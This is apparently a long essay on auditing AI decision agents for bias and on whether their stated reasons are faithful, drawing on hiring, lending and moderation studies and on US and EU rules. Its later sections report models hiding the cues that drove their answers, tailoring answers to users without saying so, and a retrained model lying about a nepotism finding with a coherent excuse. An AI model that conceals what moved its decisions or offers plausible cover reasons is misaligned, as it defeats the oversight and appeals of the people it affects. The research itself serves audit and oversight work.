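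*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives code for such an audit and tries it on an invented loan-servicing agent. The agent reads repayment histories and proposes adverse actions, such as freezing an account. Its data has no gender field, but it guesses gender from the customer's name. The synthetic log covers 6,000 accounts and has a planted defect: at the same repayment risk, the agent is harsher when it guesses that the customer is a woman.

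The code first compares the raw rates. The agent proposed adverse action on 36.9% of accounts it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's, a gap of 5.7 points. The code then sorts the accounts into ten bands by the risk score that the agent saw, calculates the gap within each band, and averages the ten gaps:

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{n}\,(f_k - m_k)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of accounts in band $k$, $n$ is the total, and $f_k$ and $m_k$ are the adverse-action rates in that band for presumed women and presumed men. The result is 6.0 points, so differences in risk don't explain the gap.

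As a check, the code fits a logistic regression to estimate how the guess about gender changes the odds of adverse action when risk stays the same. The estimated coefficient is 0.36, close to the planted value of 0.35, which means the odds are about 1.4 times as high for presumed women as for presumed men. The method can therefore recover a known defect, but this test doesn't measure how common such defects are in real agents. The four-fifths rule would not have flagged this defect, because the agent took no adverse action against 63.1% of presumed women and 68.8% of presumed men, a ratio of 0.92, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

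The comparison depends heavily on the risk score. If the score exaggerated women's risk, sorting by it would make part of the bias look justified. Darapaneni and colleagues also note that the audit can't show whether the agent used its guess directly or relied on something correlated with it.

The code also counts customers whose gender the agent guessed wrongly. Of these 902 customers, 314 faced adverse action, and the code labels all 314 as harmed by the wrong guess. That count seems too high, because the 35% rate of adverse action among the misjudged customers lies between the rates for the two presumed groups. Most of the 314 would probably have faced adverse action even if the agent had guessed correctly.

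This audit still depends on the agent's logged reasoning, because the reasoning trace is the lender's only record of the agent's guesses. If the agent never wrote its guesses down, as in the hiring study, the auditor would need group labels from somewhere else.

### Changing one detail and keeping the rest

In a paired test, the auditor submits two versions of a case that differ in one detail and checks whether the decision changes. For the refund agent, this could mean sending the same receipt and message under two different names. The test doesn't need a risk score because the qualifications, or the strength of the claim, are the same in both versions.

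Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test of this kind on 14 models. They paired fictional applicants who differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or White, and matched the pairs with about 6,000 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs and could answer only "yes" or "no", so the researchers had no stated reasons to examine.

Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer provide no information about which group the model favors. McNemar's test, which Karvonen and Marks also used, therefore looks only at the pairs with different answers:

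$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White applicant succeeded, and $c$ is the number in which only the Black applicant did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 points in favor of White applicants. The test statistic is about 186. If names made no difference, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

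Comparing responses within each pair also shows how often the model's answer changed with the name, which the groups' success rates don't show. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but the gap between the two groups' success rates was only 3.0 points because most of the differences cancelled out.

An auditor still has to decide which details to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes a system that automates this step for hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, the system creates pairs of cases, one with the factor stronger and one with it weaker. It reports the factor if McNemar's test finds an effect and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

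One study found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. However, of the seven models tested, only QwQ-32B had a hidden preference for Spanish fluency in hiring. The other six cited it openly enough for the study's system to discard it as a hidden bias. The study therefore supports testing outcomes, but gives less support to the claim that stated reasons reveal nothing about decisions.

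### Hiring audits from 2026

The results of recent audits are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that none of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favored White applicants. Four showed no significant gap, and nine favored Black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

These gaps are much smaller than the 12 points Karvonen and Marks found. That may be because the prompts gave the company's name and location but no description of its culture and no instruction to be selective, the details that brought the bias back in the earlier study. The two studies also used mostly different models, so it's hard to be sure why the results differ.

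In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models score synthetic résumés for 14 jobs on a 100-point scale, under names associated with five racial or ethnic groups. Scores from MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B didn't differ significantly between groups, but Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores had 29 significant differences. For example, it gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. A separate test with Indian surnames associated with different castes found no significant effect in any model.

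Roy and colleagues warn that a lack of significant findings doesn't prove a model neutral. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, scored one résumé at 55 under the surname Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, and some go in the opposite direction, so the 23-point gap could be noise rather than bias, though it would matter to the applicant either way.

A yes-or-no decision can also hide a change that a score would show. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted every version when it had to answer yes or no. An auditor who counted only shortlisting decisions would have seen no effect.

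Average gaps can also hide differences in how a model weighs each group's qualifications. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 172,800 pairings of invented freelancers and projects. The study used a factorial design, varying skills, experience, price, apparent gender and other details in every combination. Gender and ethnicity had very little effect on the average score. But the model gave different weight to signals of competence depending on the freelancer's group, which a test that varied only names would not reveal.

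The worst results came from six small open-weight models. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the wording of the job posting and found that phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" led the models to rate non-White candidates much lower. The effect was 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means neither group tends to score higher and 1 means every White candidate outscores every non-White one. However, the profiles stated each candidate's race, and a follow-up test suggested that this label was the main cause. Few real résumés state race, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

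The size and direction of bias therefore depend on the model and the text around the case. A shop can't rely on someone else's audit of the same model, and would have to test its refund agent with its own prompt and rules.

### Causes and delays

A gap in rates doesn't show what caused it. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language on Meta's careers page was making the models favor Black and female applicants. They deleted those passages and ran the test again, but the bias remained about the same size. They needed a new experiment to rule out this one explanation, and the outcomes alone didn't indicate what to test next.

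Outcomes also arrive late. The shop refused the 3 March request the same day and reversed its decision three weeks later, so for most of March the case would have looked like an uncontested refusal. Recent refusals will seem more accurate than old ones unless the auditor groups cases by decision date and follows each group for the same length of time. A loan can take years to go bad, and by then the lender may have replaced the model with one that behaves differently. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models went from favoring White applicants in 2023 to slightly favoring Black applicants in 2024 and showing no significant gap in 2026. Paired tests avoid this delay because they measure the decision itself, but they can't show whether the decision was right.

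### The refusals nobody appealed

An auditor sees outcomes for only some decisions, and the decisions themselves affect which ones. A lender, for example, learns whether approved borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have. This is called the selective labels problem.

In the refund example, customers appealed 400 of 2,000 refusals and won 160 of those appeals. It would be easy to report that 40% of refusals are wrong. But that is the share among people who appealed, and they probably had better claims, or more patience, than those who didn't. Assuming that the shop decides appeals correctly, the log establishes only this much:

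| Refusals | Number | Fewest that could be wrong | Most that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Appealed and upheld | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Not appealed | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| All refusals | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 1,760 (88%) |

The true share of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 88%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the shop can't tell from the appeal figures where in that range the true share falls. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. After a year the shop would have 24,000 refusals, but if the proportions stayed the same, the range would still be 8% to 88%.

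The gap also makes comparisons between groups unreliable. If customers who write in a second language appeal less often, the agent could wrongly refuse them more often and still have fewer of their refusals reversed. Wrong approvals are even harder to detect, because customers rarely appeal against a refund they weren't owed.

One remedy is to review a random sample of the 1,600 unappealed refusals. Staff look at the customer's message, photo and order history and decide whether the refund was due. If 10% of the sampled refusals were wrong, the shop could estimate that about 160 of the 1,600 were wrong. Adding the 160 reversals gives about 320 wrong refusals, or 16% of all refusals, subject to sampling error. The sample has to be random because staff who choose the cases themselves will tend to pick unusual ones.

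Like the coders, the reviewers should decide before they see what the agent did. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend this order for human oversight generally. Appeals clerks already know that the agent refused the case. If that leads them to uphold some refusals wrongly, the share of wrong refusals could be higher than 88%.

A review works well when the file contains the answer, as it usually does for a missing receipt. It works less well for the 300 refusals a month for suspected abuse, because the file may not show whether the customer is honest. For these, the shop could approve a small random share of the cases the agent would have refused and then check, for example, whether the customer soon makes several similar claims. At 5%, the shop would pay 15 extra refunds a month, each representing 20 similar cases. It would need several months to learn much from so few, and it would have to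 mark these approvals in the log so that nobody mistakes them for the agent's decisions.

Random approval is reasonable only when a wrong approval does little damage. A shop can afford 15 doubtful refunds, but a lender that approves applicants at random may leave some of them with debts they can't repay. A platform that removes death threats couldn't leave up a random 5% of them, so it would have to review a sample of its removals instead.

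## The case for holding deciders to the reasons they give

On the third view, a reason is an account that the decider owes to the people it affects, even if the agent wrote it after deciding. A stated reason gives a refused customer something to dispute, which a sample review or a random approval does not. A customer who reads "no receipt" can send the receipt, or point out that the shop paid somebody else who had none.

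### The argument from accountability

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue for treating AI systems' reasons as audit evidence. They borrow the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a shop's appeals desk. It can't look inside an official's head, so it judges the account the official gives, and Nguyen and colleagues would judge a model's account in the same way. They call the model a "proxy actor" because it can't bear responsibility, which stays with the people who chose its training data and instructions.

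They then tested whether a model's reasons reflect those choices. They trained two versions of each of three small open-weight models, one on everyday rules about fairness and cheating and the other on self-serving versions of the same rules written by another language model. The models faced 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant in a personnel department learns that favoritism got an unqualified person a job, and must either process the decision quietly or leak it to the candidate who lost out. Two people sorted a sample of the stated reasons without knowing which version had produced them.

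The original Llama model based 40% of its reasons on safety rules and another 40% on moral principles. The version trained on self-serving rules based 85% on self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Each percentage comes from about 20 answers, and the shift was much weaker in Qwen, another of the three models.

The reasons changed with the training, but they don't show that the training was the cause, because the original Llama also gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time when instructed to break norms. An auditor who found such reasons in a log would know something was wrong, but would need the version fields to tell whether the model or the prompt had caused it.

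The models trained on self-serving rules explained themselves at least as explicitly and consistently as the others, which complicates the argument for holding deciders to their reasons. In one case, the retrained Llama chose to report that a nepotism investigation had found nothing, and justified the lie by citing confidentiality and the company's reputation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a coherent excuse for a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one. A forum that judges accounts by their coherence would therefore miss the worst cases.

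### When an innocent reason hides a forbidden one

The main objection is that a decider with a forbidden motive can always cite a permitted one. In the résumé tests, Claude 4 Sonnet's reason for rejecting Todd Baker would have satisfied most readers, but the same résumé succeeded under another name. Explanations written after the decision make this easier. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites earlier work showing that providers can exploit the ambiguity of such explanations to pick ones that are difficult to contest.

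Supporters of the third view can reply that giving a reason also commits the shop to applying it in other cases. If the refund agent turns one customer down because the photo shows a packing slip, an auditor can check whether any of the 8,000 approved claims had photos that show one too. If any do, the shop has to refund the first customer or explain why it treated that customer differently. Supporters of outcome statistics also ask for comparisons across customers, but here the auditor can use the stated reason to choose which customers to compare.

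The reply works only when the reasons are specific. An auditor can search other cases for packing slips, but not for requests that "did not meet our standards". The reason Claude gave, that Baker's background might keep him out of the top tier, is almost as hard to check, because real applicants rarely have identical résumés and the model could give a similar reason for nearly any ranking. The search also requires access to other people's cases, which an auditor may have but a refused customer doesn't.

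### What American lenders must tell people they refuse

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses a credit application to give specific principal reasons. According to the rule's text, as quoted by a user of the compliance forum BankersOnline, the lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

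The reasons must also be true. An official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is stricter than the argument from accountability, since a sensible reason composed afterwards would break the rule if the lender had refused on other grounds. The lender also may not just tick the nearest item on a standard form. In an example from the regulation's appendix, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

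The law otherwise requires little. The CFPB's interpretation doesn't require a specific number of reasons and suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender could therefore give "length of employment" as the reason without saying how long would have been enough.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders that use complex models. According to a banner on the bureau's archived post *Innovation spotlight*, its position at the time was that lenders may not use technology for which they can't provide accurate reasons. The banner still refers readers to the circular, but the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, the same day it withdrew a second one on the proper use of the sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

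America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's notice, which calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for lawyers who want to keep using them in court. The duty to give accurate reasons never depended on the circular, because it comes from the regulation and its official interpretation, but lenders have lost a clear statement that using a complicated model does not excuse them from it.

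A larger change came in 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule in force since 21 July removes the "effects test", which could make a lending policy unlawful for its unequal results, whatever the lender intended. None of the three changes Cooley lists concerns the duty to give reasons. NCLC, a critic of the rule, notes that the test had been in Regulation B since 1977 and that the bureau now denies that the Act covers unequal effects at all.

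Under the amended regulation, a gap in refusal rates carries less legal weight, and more depends on the letter each applicant receives. This worsens the problem of innocent-sounding reasons. Statistics may still help prove deliberate discrimination, but a lender whose letters look proper now has less to fear from a gap it can't explain.

Checking that the letters are true is also difficult when a complex model makes the decision. Shanklin and colleagues show that three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so whether a lender's reasons look accurate could depend on which measure its auditor chooses.

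### Europe's public record of moderation reasons

The EU applies the idea to online platforms on a much larger scale. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's content as illegal or contrary to its terms must issue a statement of reasons. The statement gives the grounds and, where relevant, says whether the platform used automated tools. Platforms must also send an entry for each decision to a public database without undue delay. They publish transparency reports with totals for the same activity, so outsiders can check whether the totals match the database.

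Platforms' statements often don't match their transparency reports. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630.27 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025, the first period covered by new standard report templates. The table compares the number of actions platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, which should be the same in the statements and the reports.

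| Platform | In the database (millions) | In the platform's report (millions) | Report ÷ database (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.93 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | about 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | about 29 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 180 |
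| X | none | 20.87 | no ratio |

X is the extreme case, with 20.87 million such actions in its report and none in the database. X submits statements only about illegal content, and nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements concern synthetic media. It marked almost all of them as decided without automation and on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. In an earlier audit, they found that X disclosed heavy use of full automation in its reports but not in its statements. They scored the quality of each platform's data from 1 to 5, and X got 1.00 for its database entries and 4.67 for its report, which tied for the best. They suspect that separate teams prepare the entries and the report.

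Meta's contradiction looks similar but may be milder. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet they labeled none of their statements as fully automated. When the researchers counted partly automated decisions as automated, Facebook's two sources nearly matched, so the mismatch may come from where Meta draws the line between "partly" and "fully" automated.

An earlier study of Instagram alone shows that one gap can have many explanations. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the account terminations in Instagram's first four reports with the matching entries in the database. For the third period, the report listed 18.0 million terminations and the database 12.6 million, a shortfall of 30%. For the fourth, the database had more, with 23.7 million against 18.5 million in the report. The gap was widest in the first period, with 9.5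 million in the report and 0.1 million in the database, probably because the database opened only on 26 September 2023.

One possible cause is that Instagram's reports count "terminations" while its statements refer to "restrictions", which could include milder measures. That might explain the surplus in the fourth period, but not the earlier shortfalls. Sekwenz and colleagues also cite Instagram's risk assessment, in which the company acknowledged that it generates some database entries afterwards from its logs. An outside audit they cite found no standard process for reconciling the two sources.

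They also treat it as an inconsistency that the categories in Instagram's first report don't add up to the total. Of 76.3 million removals, 71.4 million fell under none of the named policies. The total is labeled as including other violations, so it may be correct, but in that case Instagram gave no specific reason for 94% of its removals. An "other" category that large can hide the main reason for refusal. The next report added a category for spam, which accounted for 29.6 million removals.

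A mismatch of this kind proves that the platform's two accounts can't both be complete and correct under the same definitions. A regulator is then entitled to ask which one is wrong. The mismatch doesn't show whether the platform lied, lost records or counted different things, nor is it evidence that any particular post should have stayed up. Regulators can't settle that last question from the database either, because its entries contain only descriptive data and don't link to the posts. Agreement between the accounts doesn't prove that they're correct, since a platform could fill both from the same faulty log.

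### Logs under the AI Act

Checking an account later requires records, and the EU's AI Act will make some operators keep them. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it is working. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use the system.

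The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

The three articles require a record of events, but not a logged reason for each decision. The retention period is also short for some purposes. A lender that deleted its logs after six months couldn't check the reasons for a loan that failed in its third year, though financial rules may require the lender to keep its logs longer.

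### True reasons that don't help

A reason can be specific, true and well documented and still be useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained the refusal by citing the assets. If the family reduced its assets below the limit and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

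Arunkumar V asks whether some change to the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. Suppose the refusal has $k$ separate grounds, $R_1$ to $R_k$, each a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal. Let $C$ be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request itself. The explanation offers a way out only if it touches every ground:

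$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, k$$

For the family, $R_1$ contains the assets and $R_2$ contains the home. Citing only the assets fails because it misses $R_2$. One reason is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. That happened in one of the seven rule systems in the study, a model of GitHub permissions in which every ground for refusal involved the user's role. The other six systems covered cloud software and benefits such as food assistance and student aid. In 95% to 100% of their refusals with two or more grounds, no single true reason was enough. These percentages count every possible combination of facts once, so they don't indicate how often real applicants face the problem.

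Twenty language models then explained a sample of refusals, given the rules and the facts of each case. On refusals with several possible grounds, the strongest commercial models gave the person a way to get approved 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. When there were four or more grounds, the commercial models averaged only 84%. Of all the explanations that fully stated at least one true ground, 37% would have left the person refused after acting on them.

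An audit that checks only whether reasons are true can't detect whether acting on them would work. In Arunkumar V's tests, whether an explanation named a true reason predicted whether acting on it would work no better than chance. LLM judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct, and rated 84% to 89% of the explanations at 4 or 5 out of 5. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one of the same judges, GPT-6 Luna, separated the useful explanations from the useless ones almost perfectly.

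The problem also helps explain why measures of faithfulness disagree. The measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare include sufficiency, which tests whether the cited facts alone still lead to the decision, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether removing those facts changes it. "Your assets are too high" passes the sufficiency test because high assets are enough for a refusal, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the family would still be refused because of the home.

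Asking a model to name every rule behind a refusal improved results by 14 to 61 percentage points for every open model that had room to improve. Asking it to tell the person exactly what to change didn't help. Three small models usually proposed a concrete change when asked, but making that change would have reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time. The same three models did best, at 95% on average, when the prompt contained a complete list of grounds computed from the rules. An operator can compute that list if it has written its rules as code, but this is harder when a language model interprets the rules case by case, as many decision agents do.

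Arunkumar V concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should name every reason, or at least mention that there is more than one. Regulation B requires only the principal reasons and discourages long lists. If the 300 monthly refusals for suspected abuse each listed every reason, fraudsters would learn what to avoid. When applicants can't change the grounds for refusal, such as citizenship, an honest letter would say that reapplying won't help.

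The refund agent has this problem because it logs only one code per refusal. A customer who lost the receipt and also missed the 30-day window might be refused under "missing receipt", find the receipt, and then be refused again for being late. An auditor would be misled too. If the shop stopped asking for receipts, some of the 900 customers refused under that code would still not get a refund, and the log doesn't show how many. It would show this only if the agent checked every rule in every case and recorded each one that the request failed.

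## Do stated reasons show what moved the decision?

A refund log could list every rule a request failed and still leave out what led the agent to refuse. For example, the agent might cite a missing receipt when refusing a customer who does lack one, even though it has refunded other customers without receipts. A note about earlier complaints on this customer's account may have led to the refusal. The stated reason would then be true but unfaithful, because it doesn't reflect what moved the decision.

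Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems or how well it matches human reasoning. If an agent rejects a valid receipt because the paper is creased, and writes exactly that, its reason is faithful, but no appeals clerk would accept it. An agent that writes "no proof of payment" when it actually based its decision on the account note misleads the auditor with a plausible reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues call models' explanations of their own decisions "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. An auditor who reads 50 reasons and finds them all plausible has therefore learned very little about whether they are faithful.

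Researchers have no record of the true causes of a model's decisions to compare with its stated reasons, so they test for faithfulness indirectly. They plant a cue and check whether the model mentions it, change the factor that the reason names and see whether the decision changes, or show an observer the reason and see whether it helps the observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

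### Planting a cue

A cue test adds something to the input that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the answer changes to match the hint, researchers know the hint was one cause and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues used this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes a multiple-choice version in which the correct answer was always (a). Models could pick up the pattern and then justify a biased answer without mentioning the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) to models that write a long reasoning trace before they answer. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and a claim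 that someone had obtained the answers without permission. The traces didn't always mention the hint.

How often models appear to disclose a hint depends on how researchers word the hint and how they score the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) reused the six kinds of hint in blunter form, for example by attributing an answer to a Stanford professor. This may raise both how often models follow a hint and how often they admit it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the judging model checks for "any reference to a professor, academic authority, or Stanford affiliation". A trace could pass by mentioning the professor once, even if the model then claimed to have ignored the advice.

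In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions that invite an opinion, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They included a cue about what the user would like to hear, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, or an expert or a novice. Under their stricter standard, a trace counted as disclosing the cue only if the model wrote that it intended to tailor its answer.

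The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a batch of retrieved emails. All 15 models disclosed the tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also disclosed less when it had to infer the preference from raw material than when it received a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most 7 points.

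For an auditor, the most useful figure is the share of cases in which the answer follows the cue but the trace doesn't disclose it:

$$U = F\,(1 - V)$$

Here $F$ is the share of answers that follow the cue and $V$ is the share of those answers whose trace discloses the tailoring. If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those have traces that disclose the tailoring, $U$ is 20%.

Some of these undisclosed matches are probably coincidences. Each cue came in two opposite versions, so a model that took a side but ignored the cue would match it about half the time. The pooled match rate was between 43% and 58% in every condition. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the same model hadn't taken a side without the cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Part of the gap could also arise if models attend less to what tools return. The résumé tests by Karvonen and Marks avoid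 this problem because the decision flipped when only the demographic details changed.

The result still matters for the refund agent, which gets most of its information about a customer through lookup tools. The note about earlier complaints would arrive this way, and the agent would have to infer what it implied. In Gema and colleagues' tests, models' stated reasons generally mentioned cues of this kind least often.

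### Changing the factor that the reason names

An auditor can also test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. For the refusal of 3 March, the auditor would replace the photo of the packing slip with a photo of a valid receipt and leave everything else the same. If the agent now approves the request, the packing slip mattered. The account note may have mattered too, since the agent might have accepted a packing slip from someone without such a note. If the agent still refuses, the reason may be unfaithful, or the request may have failed a second rule that the agent didn't mention.

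Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had each model classify a text, for example a movie review as positive or negative. The model then tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and classified the edited version. The researchers measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the answer. If an edit didn't change the answer, the model was wrong about what would change its decision.

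They tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Larger models did much better. The flip rate rose by about 12 points with each doubling in size, or roughly 70 points over the six or so doublings in that range. The trend can't continue far beyond that, because a flip rate can't exceed 100%.

The prompt also mattered. In one condition, the model had to identify the main evidence for its answer before editing that evidence. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the answer less often. Asking for the rationale first made the explanations look better but also made them less faithful. A shop that adjusts its prompt until the refund agent's reasons read well could also make those reasons less faithful without noticing.

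A successful flip is fairly weak evidence, though. Changing "dull" to "brilliant" throughout a review will flip almost any model's verdict, whatever the model had relied on. The tasks also had only two possible answers, and the texts were much simpler than a customer's file.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests based on edited inputs suit language models. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change the result. Some models still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. An auditor can reduce these problems by running the original request several times, along with a version that has an irrelevant edit, such as a reworded greeting. If the agent reverses its decision in those runs as often as it does when the auditor supplies a valid receipt, the test hasn't shown that the receipt affects the decision.

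### Letting an observer predict the next decision

The best evidence in favor of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They criticize cue tests for depending on models falling for planted hints, which newer models do less often. In their view, a faithful explanation should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar cases. For example, someone who reads that the refund agent rejected a packing slip should be better at predicting what it will do with the next one.

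In their test, the observer is another language model. It sees a case, the tested model's answer and a second, similar case, and predicts the tested model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Let $A_0$ be the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it. The normalized simulatability gain is then

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

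The NSG is the share of the observer's errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of a possible 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the observer less accurate.

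Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit, and deciding whom a car should hit in a moral dilemma. In most datasets, the paired cases were real records that differed in at most two features. The results are averages over five models that served as observers.

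Explanations helped the observers predict every model's behavior. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, corresponding to a rise in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 points. The conclusions stayed the same when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

An explanation might help an observer simply because it is sensible, even if the model has no insight into its own decisions. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families:

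| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Second as a share of first (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The difference is statistically solid, but explanations from an outside model that had merely reached the same answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what the observer learned in this test could have come from any competent account of the decision. Such an account is useful to an auditor, but the result isn't strong evidence that the tested model was reporting on itself.

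Some explanations misled observers. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

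The benefit also varied a lot by subject. Averaged over all the models, the NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Randomness in the models' answers explains some of the remaining errors, but not most. For Qwen3-32B, the NSG with explanations was 35.6%, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

### How both sets of results can hold

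Stated reasons can improve prediction on average and still omit the factor that matters in a particular case. Suppose an auditor tries to predict the refund agent's decisions on 100 requests, each similar to one in the log. The auditor gets 70 right without the stated reasons and 80 right with them, because the reasons show that the agent rejects packing slips and accepts bank statements. The NSG is 10 out of a possible 30, or 33%, near the top of the range that Mayne and colleagues found.

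Now suppose the note about earlier complaints decided 10 of the 20 requests that the auditor still got wrong, and the agent never mentioned it. The score would be the same. The reasons would be a good guide to how the agent treats documents, but the auditor could learn nothing from them about how it treats people who complain.

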